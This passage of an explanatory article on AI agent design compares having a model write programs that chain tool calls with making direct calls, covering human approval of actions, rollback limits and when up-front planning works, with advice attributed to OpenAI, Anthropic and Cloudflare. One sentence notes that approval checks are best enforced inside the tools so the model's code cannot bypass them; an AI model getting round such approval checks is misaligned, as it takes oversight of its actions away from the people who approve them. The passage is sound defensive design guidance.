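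This gives the overseer more certainty than approving a written plan, because they approve the exact action that will run. But they see only that action, not the purpose of the whole task. Rejecting an action ends the program without undoing earlier ones, and a separate rollback can reverse only the actions for which the developer has written an undo step. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* advises developers to enforce approval inside the tools, where the model's code can't bypass it.

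### Planning further ahead in predictable environments

The link that Chen and colleagues observed between planning and uncertainty arises because a plan written at the start is more likely to stay valid in a predictable environment. They also warn that dividing a task more finely doesn't always help, since the instructions for a step may not match what the agent needs when it reaches that step. Their evidence comes from research papers, and they acknowledge that it under-represents unpublished engineering work in industry.

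Company advice follows this pattern. OpenAI recommends a program when the sequence of steps is predictable and code can work out the inputs for later calls, and direct calls when each result should influence the model's next decision. Anthropic similarly considers programs a poor fit when Claude has to think about every result before making the next call.

Anthropic lists search among the best uses for programs, while OpenAI recommends direct calls for "adaptive search", but they may have different parts of the work in mind. Code can filter hundreds of search results by a fixed rule, but the choice of the next query often depends on the results of the last one. An agent can filter results with a program and let the model choose each query. OpenAI advises developers to start with direct calls and compare both approaches on their own tasks, measuring answer quality as well as tokens, time and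 cost.

Plan modes are compatible with the pattern, even though OpenAI recommends them for ambiguous tasks. A coding agent in plan mode first reads the project and asks the user questions, which removes some of the uncertainty before it commits to a plan. The plan is usually broad and leaves individual edits and commands for later, when the agent can see the result of each one.
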